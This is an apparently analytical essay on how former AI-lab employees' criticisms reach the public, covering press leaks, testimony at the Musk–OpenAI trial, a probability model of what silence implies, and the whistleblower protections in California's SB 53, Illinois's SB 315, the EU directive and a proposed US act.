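OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. That October, Fortune (2024) reported that staff had "just nine days" to test its safety before the launch. This is the kind of detail Platformer had asked for, since readers can compare it with the company's testing policy or with the time spent on another model. But the report came five months after the launch, too late for anyone to use it to press OpenAI for more testing before release. The figure also came from unnamed sources, so readers had to trust Fortune's judgement of them.

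A named statement can also come late and lack such detail. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI near the end of 2024 and announced it in late January 2025. He called the race towards AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had solved the problem of keeping AI to human goals. For *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, Nolan (2025) asked him for more details outside normal working hours and got no immediate reply. Adler's delay was short and may have had an innocent reason, such as a holiday or a wish to think. It also did the public little harm, because his warning would have meant much the same in November.

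Tom Cunningham's criticism of OpenAI became public even though he did not publish it. Cunningham, a data scientist on the company's economic research team, left in September 2025 and posted a parting message for his colleagues. In December, Wired reported on the message in a longer investigation. According to the magazine, OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing unwelcome findings, such as estimates of how many jobs AI might replace, and at least two employees had quit over the issue.

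Gizmodo's readers saw a slightly stronger version of Cunningham's criticism than Wired's readers did. Wired described him as writing that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm. Gizmodo's summary of the Wired article said he had written that the team was already more or less working as that advocacy arm.

Cunningham had less room to exaggerate in his leaked message than he would have had in a public statement, because he was writing for people who knew the team's work and could contradict him. Wired also reported a memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that a company that builds AI should work on solutions and not only publish research about problems. Together, the two documents make it fairly clear that there was a real disagreement, but an outsider cannot judge who was right without the research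 that OpenAI held back. Leakers also choose which messages the public sees, as in the dispute over Greg Brockman's political donations, which Lovely reported from internal Slack posts.

By then Cunningham worked at METR, which needs the labs' cooperation for much of its work. That would give him a reason to leave the matter alone, though he may simply have considered it finished.

Anonymous interviews can show how widespread a worry is, which a single leaked message cannot. In November 2026, Axios reported on disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on more than two dozen such interviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) says some employees feared that their companies' unreleased systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. Some wanted to halt all training of new models, while others believed people would always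 be able to control AI. The number of interviews makes it unlikely that Axios mistook one person's grievance for a general mood. But the sources were people "familiar with the debates", so a reader cannot tell how many worked at each company or how many made any particular claim.

### Court filings and testimony

The former employees who tried to join Musk's case wanted a court to hear them under their own names. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed a brief for them arguing that taking control of OpenAI away from its nonprofit parent would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

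Todor Markov attached a three-page declaration that went much further. He accused Sam Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known of the exit agreements. He also called the company's charter, its published statement of principles, a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. OpenAI did not respond directly to his accusation against Altman. It replied that the nonprofit would remain in place, and pointed out that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic, which already had the corporate structure OpenAI was planning to adopt.

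Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her decide the legal questions. Those assertions were the most useful part for the public, which could still read them in the press.

The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she appeared on the same day as a former director and an expert on nonprofits, and that each suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Campbell testified that the company had turned from research towards products. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports her example, that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

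This appears to be the incident Kokotajlo complained about in 2024. He had already told The New York Times that the test took place in India and that, from what he had heard, the board had not approved it. Campbell later testified about it under oath. Microsoft's test took place around the end of 2022. The public first read about it about a year and a half after the test, and a jury heard about it about three and a half years after the test.

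Campbell's 2024 farewell message said only in general terms that changes at OpenAI had unsettled her. In court, lawyers asked her for details. Testifying also gave her some protection that she lacked when writing the message. A private confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse anyone from answering questions in court, and a company would struggle to punish a witness for answering truthfully.

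Other witnesses mostly put their names to criticisms that the public had already heard in some form. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that Mira Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) noted that such criticisms were not new. But Murati, unlike an anonymous source, risked a perjury charge if she lied, and Musk's opponents could challenge what his witnesses said.

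OpenAI's side had witnesses too. Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Fortune. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that several witnesses disputed that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. One was Joshua Achiam, who became its "chief futurist" in February when OpenAI dissolved the team he led. Achiam had worked on safety and had publicly criticised his employer in the past, so he is difficult to dismiss as a loyalist. People with inside knowledge can testify under oath in good faith and still disagree about what happened to a company's priorities.

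A trial also gives the public a selective account, because each side chooses witnesses who help its case, and Musk owned a competitor of OpenAI. ABC News reported that Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". On 18 May the jury took only two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict therefore does not settle the conflict between Campbell's evidence and Achiam's.

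### An invented example of silence

Most possible problems at a lab never come up in a lawsuit, and an outsider has to decide what to conclude when nobody says anything. Take an invented case. An outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem. If it does, 20 people who have left would know. If it doesn't, nobody raises a false alarm. Let s be the chance that all 20 stay silent about a real problem. After hearing nothing, the outsider should put the chance that the problem exists at

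0.5 × s ÷ (0.5 × s + 0.5) = s ÷ (s + 1).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has a hidden problem, and each of 20 former employees who would know about it would speak with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If the problem exists, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so their silence lowers the chance of a problem from 50% to about 11%. If each would speak with a probability of only 1%, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and their silence lowers the chance of a problem only to about 45%.

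Former employees' silence about a lab is reassuring if they feel free to criticise it, but nearly worthless as evidence if they fear retaliation. A lab with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to want its former staff to feel free to speak.

What outsiders can infer from silence also depends on how many people would have known about a problem. If only three former employees would have seen it, and each had a 10% chance of speaking, silence lowers the chance of a problem only from 50% to about 42%. Silence should therefore be weaker evidence about a decision that a few executives made in private than about one that a whole department watched.

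The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently. Former employees of one lab have usually signed similar contracts, hold the same kind of shares and have seen the same colleagues lose their jobs, so one frightening event can silence all of them together. Suppose there is an even chance that such an event has happened. If it has, each of the 20 would speak with a probability of 1%, and if it hasn't, 19%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that everyone stays silent about a real problem is now

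0.5 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.5 × 0.81²⁰ ≈ 42%.

If the 20 people share a fear of retaliation, the chance of a hidden problem after total silence is about 29%, compared with 11% if they decide separately. The chance is higher because one well-publicised dismissal can scare all of them into silence, whereas people deciding separately would each have to lose their nerve for the problem to stay hidden.

Former employees can also encourage one another. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. thezvi calls what followed a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they had kept to themselves once others do so. Robinson wrote that he was "joining a parade of former colleagues". Ten resignations in one season are therefore weaker evidence than ten resignations by people who reached the same conclusion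 independently. But if each of the ten describes something she saw herself, her account still counts separately, whatever prompted it.

### When former employees are wrong

Real former employees sometimes raise false alarms. If each of the 20 had even a 2% chance of sincerely reporting a problem that did not exist, there would be about a 33% chance that at least one would do so. As the labs grow and more people leave, the public should expect to hear more warnings, both mistaken and accurate.

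An honest critic can be mistaken because she saw only part of the work. She may know that her team had four days for a test, but not that another team had already spent a month on the same question. Kokotajlo's account of the Bing test relied partly on what other people had told him, and a reader in 2024 could not easily have distinguished it from office gossip. Campbell's testimony now supports his account, but much gossip is never corroborated.

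Critics also generalise about their colleagues. In his resignation post, which Understanding AI quotes, Coxon claimed that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Many do seem to take the possibility seriously, but the employees in the Axios report disagreed about whether people could keep control of AI, so he was presenting one view among them as everyone's.

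Even accurate testimony can be out of date. Campbell's evidence about 2022 helps explain how OpenAI's habits developed, but it shows little about how the company tested its models in 2026.

Companies can find it hard to correct the record. When three dismissed researchers criticised OpenAI in October 2026, the company replied that it generally keeps "individual employment matters private", according to *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* in Financial Express. That reply is convenient for a company with something to hide, but a fair employer might also give it to protect former staff from embarrassment. In either case, the public hears a detailed accusation and a vague reply.

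Spider's Web argues against both silencing employees completely and turning every internal dispute into a public leak. The labs ask for a lot of trust, since they build the models, run many of the tests and set some of the rules for releasing the models. A critic's claim is more credible when a document or a second witness supports it, and readers can ask for that support without assuming she is dishonest.

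### Whether criticism changes what companies do

In November 2026, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and concentrates on risks from AI, published an article by Rob Wiblin arguing that employees should object loudly, and sometimes resign and speak in public. He thinks this has worked remarkably well for the small effort it took, because many people at the labs want to do the right thing and the companies fear that talented staff will leave or refuse to join. He adds that events are moving too fast to wait for legislation.

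Former employees' criticism could plausibly influence an AI lab because good researchers are scarce. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, a lab would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it to. Former employees no longer have that bargaining power, but they can give facts and arguments to current researchers who do, and they can discourage potential recruits.

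Wiblin discusses disputes at three companies, and they give his argument mixed support. Anthropic had been privately promoting a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model. The Secretary would have to prove the danger was imminent, and any order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents.

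After the text leaked and critics attacked it online, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. But when Wiblin wrote, it still had not offered to let states halt training, the power he cared about most. He does not suggest that former employees in particular were responsible for the concession the critics won.

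Public anger did not reverse the three dismissals at OpenAI. The company signed contracts with outside safety assessors in November, but it had promised to do so before the dismissals, so the contracts are weak evidence that the protest achieved anything.

Google's partial retreat over its lifetime ban on criticism is the best support for Wiblin's argument, because it came within two weeks of Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch making the ban public. IBTimes UK reported that dozens of their former colleagues also discussed the ban on an internal platform, and that some posted an emoji that read "1984". The subtitle of Wiblin's article, as listed in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), refers to "fresh clauses gagging staff", although Kirsch had signed his clause in 2024.

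Critics can get credit for changes that had other causes. In May 2025, less than a month after the twelve former employees filed their brief, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company, as they had asked. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked OpenAI's plans, had been negotiating with the company. The former employees may have influenced those officials, who had much more power over the outcome.

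Critics of Anthropic and critics of Google each had a public text whose contents the company could not plausibly deny. The evidence about OpenAI's dismissals stayed private, so outsiders had little to hold the company to. But criticism can reach the public without a specific document. Coxon's post disclosed no document or test result, yet it reached far more people than either text. Understanding AI suggests that a summer of news about labs losing control of their agents had prepared the audience.

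Some company leaders responded by signalling that they would slow down voluntarily, especially if their rivals did too. By late November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were telling Axios they had begun to suspect that their leaders were too focused on winning the race to care.

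## What whistleblower laws and company promises protect

An employee who thinks her lab's leaders care too much about winning can now take some of her concerns to a government agency, and in several places the law forbids her employer from punishing her for it. These laws protect former employees less, and they give very little protection to someone who wants to publish her criticism.

### The laws and their status

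California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

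New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Employees in New York rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry.

A 2019 EU directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law. From 2 August 2026, this protection explicitly covers reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to a guide to the rules by Koivula and Koch.

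The US Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law specific to AI. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate on 15 May 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

| Measure | Former employees | Subjects | Recipients | Public statements | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
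| California, SB 53 | Not mentioned | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | Not protected | Court orders, damages, legal fees |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not mentioned | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 315 | As in California, plus the state emergency agency | Not protected | No right to sue under SB 315 itself |
| New York, section 740 | Covered | Breaches of law, substantial and specific dangers to the public | Supervisors, public bodies | Not protected | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
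| EU directive | Covered | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employers, authorities | Protected in some situations | Set by each member state |
| Proposed US act | Covered | Breaches of federal law, dangers the company fails to address, security flaws | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | Not protected | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### Who has protection after leaving

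SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Early drafts also covered contractors and board members, but legislators narrowed the definition in the first week of September 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees can still report breaches of the law under an older California statute.

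The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, does not refer to former employees. If a safety tester leaves a lab on Friday and writes to the attorney general on Monday about a danger she saw the week before, she could argue that she was a covered employee when she learned of it and when she signed her confidentiality agreement. The company could reply that she was no longer an employee when she wrote. A court might well side with her, but she cannot be sure of that in advance.

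Article 4 of the EU directive covers people who report or publish information they acquired in a work relationship that has since ended. The proposed US act would explicitly cover former employees and contractors, and New York's section 740 explicitly covers former employees. So a lab employee who leaves a job in New York has clearer protection than one who leaves a job in San Francisco, although only California wrote whistleblower rules into its AI law.

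Moving to an outside evaluator creates another gap in protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that researchers who test a lab's models through a partnership are neither the lab's employees nor its contractors. The US bill would therefore protect someone who leaves OpenAI for METR if she reports what she saw as an OpenAI employee, but perhaps not if she reports what she later found at OpenAI as an evaluator.

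### Dangers and broken promises

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently would not count, and neither would a cyberattack directed by a person.

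An employee who reports a problem before any harm occurs is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that a specific and substantial danger exists. She does not have to prove it. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it describes such people as "not protected". But it is hard to judge whether a new kind of failure could injure 30 people or 60, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will discourage reporting.

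The right to report breaches of the law may be more useful. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In 2024, Jacob Hilton gave the example of staff having too little time to follow OpenAI's published testing plan. If that plan is now part of the company's framework, such a failure would break California law, and any employee could report it to the authorities.

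The rule applies only if the company is large enough. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Companies have trained bigger models since, so the list is probably longer now.

The proposed US act covers substantial and specific dangers without setting a minimum number of deaths, but it requires a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete that phrase because a company could argue that almost any response was appropriate. They also note that the bill covers only breaches of federal law, so a report that a lab had broken SB 53 might not qualify.

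None of these laws covers every serious objection to a lab's work. For example, the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch worked in Britain, where section 43J applies, but even if they had worked in Paris, their complaints about military contracts would mostly fall outside the Act.

### Who may hear the report

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, and that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The proposed US act does include members of Congress.

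Whether a law protects testimony like Jacob Coxon's to New York's city council depends partly on which recipients the law lists. The US bill protects testimony to Congress and to regulatory or law enforcement investigations, but not to a city council. Section 740 includes elected local bodies, so a former employee it covers could report a danger to the council. She would still have to report a breach of law or a specific danger, and a general warning about the future of humanity might not be enough.

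Only the EU directive gives public statements some protection. Under Article 15, a person may publish information about a breach if she has reported it to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may publish at once if she reasonably believes that the breach could pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

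The European Commission runs an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the Commission's AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. A former employee who used the tool would therefore learn within months whether anyone had acted.

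An AI employee in the United States has less reason to expect action after reporting a danger. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make companies change their practices. Because of these limits, AI employees have reason to share the doubt that discouraged many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study.

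The public may also never learn what a whistleblower reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts covered employees' reports from freedom of information requests, although it cites the wrong section, presumably by mistake. Secrecy protects the whistleblower's identity and the company's technology, but a protected report may then contribute nothing to public debate.

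### What a successful claimant receives

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. While the case continues, a court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. A judge could use that power to reinstate a dismissed tester before her dismissal deters colleagues from reporting.

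California's general whistleblower statute, as published on FindLaw, caps the fine for retaliation at $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee who suffered it. That is only 0.002% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, so the maximum for such a developer would be at least $5 million.

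Illinois copied much of the whistleblower text in California's SB 53 into its own SB 315, but left out the provisions on legal fees, proof and court orders. An employee in Illinois would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in force. Both states require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, in almost the same words, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with going beyond California on this point.

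The main remedy in the proposed US act is double back pay, which suits people who lose a job. If a lab dismisses a researcher who earns $400,000 a year and she is out of work for six months, she loses $200,000 in wages and the lab owes her $400,000. If she had resigned before making her report, and the lab responded by excluding her from a share sale, she would have lost no wages and would receive no back pay. She would have to claim the loss on her shares as compensatory damages. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, partly because the case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

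### Whether federal law could remove the state protections

Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* reports that in 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a five-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws. The order cannot repeal SB 53 by itself, so the state protections remain unless Congress or a court removes them.

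The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has one section that would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers and another titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". A law like this could weaken SB 53's whistleblower protection without repealing it. If Congress displaced California's requirement that companies publish and follow a safety framework, employees could no longer report a breach of that requirement, even if the ban on retaliation stayed in the state's Labor Code. General statutes such as section 740 are more likely to survive, because they don't regulate how companies develop models.

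Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a letter from a coalition of whistleblower groups that supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but opposes accepting federal pre-emption of state laws in exchange for it. Under that exchange, a former employee in California might gain from a federal law that explicitly covered former employees, while a current safety tester could lose the right to report a broken safety framework.

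### What the labs have promised people who left

Companies can go further than the law and promise not to punish public criticism. The five main labs have done this to very different degrees.

In May and June 2024, OpenAI made the most direct promises to former staff about equity and criticism. It published its policy for raising concerns that October. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy. But its promises to former staff still don't rule out excluding an individual critic from a share sale.

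Anthropic's promise comes closest to protecting public speech. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised not to impose non-disparagement terms on current or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Unlike most whistleblower laws, the promise covers former employees and statements to the press. But it is about safety concerns, so it may not cover someone who objects to how Anthropic treats its customers or lobbies Congress.

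Google has promised only that it won't enforce DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism against people who leave, and Meta enforced its own ban against Sarah Wynn-Williams. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 mentioned protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but this does little for a former employee who wants to criticise the company in a newspaper. Neither Meta nor xAI has made a widely reported promise to let former employees criticise it.

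An individual written release like Neel Nanda's is safer than any of these promises. A published policy gives a former employee the least certainty because the company can rewrite it.

A company could make its policy harder to ignore by including it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. A company that violates its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so California's attorney general might be able to enforce a promise that a former employee would struggle to enforce alone. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

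### Advice before speaking

People who are unsure which law or promise applies to them need advice before they speak. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded by Karl Koch, helps people at AI companies find that advice. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* mentions free legal and technical advice through such organisations. The initiative's Third Opinion service also lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

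Technical advice can be as valuable as legal advice. A former employee who saw a worrying test result may not know whether it was dangerous or normal for that kind of model. An expert could tell her whether it was serious enough to report, sparing her and the company a false alarm if it was harmless. A lawyer could then explain which facts to give an authority and which to keep out of an interview.

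This help reduces uncertainty and the cost of a first consultation, but it does not stop a company from suing. Free advice also does little about a financial loss as large as the one William Saunders feared. Transformer argues that society's knowledge of catastrophic risks should not depend on charities and on individuals willing to risk their livelihoods.

### Which costs the measures reduce

Whistleblower laws deal best with dismissal, which no longer threatens former employees. But the laws can still help them indirectly by getting a dismissed colleague reinstated, which leaves one fewer example to frighten them.

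A former employee's risk of being sued depends on who receives her information. SB 53 bars a developer from enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of law, are not liable under trade secret law. This protection also covers former employees. Neither law protects someone who gives the same document to a reporter.

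California's anti-SLAPP statute lets a person sued by a company over her remarks on a public issue ask the court to throw out a weak case early. If she succeeds, the company usually has to pay her legal fees. But a company with a strong contract claim can defeat the request, and the procedure generally isn't available in arbitration, where Meta took its case against Wynn-Williams.

It is less clear whether these laws cover exclusion from a share sale. San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address the equity threats that Saunders described to Congress. The proposed US act forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could plausibly include the right to sell shares. If so, the act would help someone excluded for reporting to a regulator, but not someone excluded for giving an interview.

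The US bill also forbids a company to "blacklist" a former employee. If OpenAI told a rival not to hire her because she had gone to a regulator, she could bring a claim against OpenAI. The ban would apparently not apply to a rival that rejected her on its own initiative, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, and the rival would never have paid her. California's general statute forbids a new employer to retaliate over a report in an earlier job, which protects her once she has been hired but may not protect her as an applicant.

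No law or company promise can restore a friendship that a whistleblower loses by speaking out. The EU directive does protect colleagues and relatives who could suffer work-related retaliation because of a whistleblower's report, so the whistleblower may worry less about getting them into trouble. SB 53 does not protect relatives in this way, which the Institute for Law & AI considers a serious gap in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

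### Publishing an opinion

If her lab's framework promised a full test, the former employee who says testers asked for three weeks and got four days could report a breach of California law to the attorney general, though the law may not protect former employees. SB 53 would not protect her if she told a radio audience the same thing. If her only complaint were that her old lab was moving too fast, she would have no breach or specific danger to report.

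Legislators designed whistleblower laws for people who need to report evidence of wrongdoing to someone who can investigate it. A former employee who wants to publish an opinion about a company's direction instead mainly needs a contract that allows it and some confidence that the company will not retaliate by interfering with her shares or her next job.

A legislature could help by voiding non-disparagement clauses for statements about AI risk made to any audience. Congress did something similar in the Speak Out Act of 2022, which made non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in sexual harassment and assault disputes if they were signed before the dispute arose. A version for AI could leave confidentiality agreements alone and still protect a former employee who says on the radio that a company is moving too fast. The *Right to Warn* signatories asked companies for this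 freedom in 2024, but the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 and the proposed US act do not provide it.

### The companies' case for limits

Labs have reasons to prefer that insiders report concerns to authorities rather than disclose them publicly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi shared some of that concern and thought that protecting too many people would make it much more likely that some would use the law unfairly against a company.

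The need to protect secrets and security partly justifies protecting reports to officials more than public statements, because an attorney general can read a file about a lab's security without publishing it. Illinois has adopted a similar compromise for the independent auditors who will check large developers every year from 2028. A company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict their notes, but it must publish a redacted version of their report.

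Trust among colleagues is a weaker reason to limit who can report to an authority than to limit what staff publish. Joshua Achiam warned that product teams would shut safety researchers out of meetings, but he was talking about publication, and a confidential report to a regulator is much less likely to have that effect. American aviation, car and rail companies also have secrets and need staff to trust one another, yet San Francisco Public Press found that federal law protects any of their employees or contractors who report a safety hazard.
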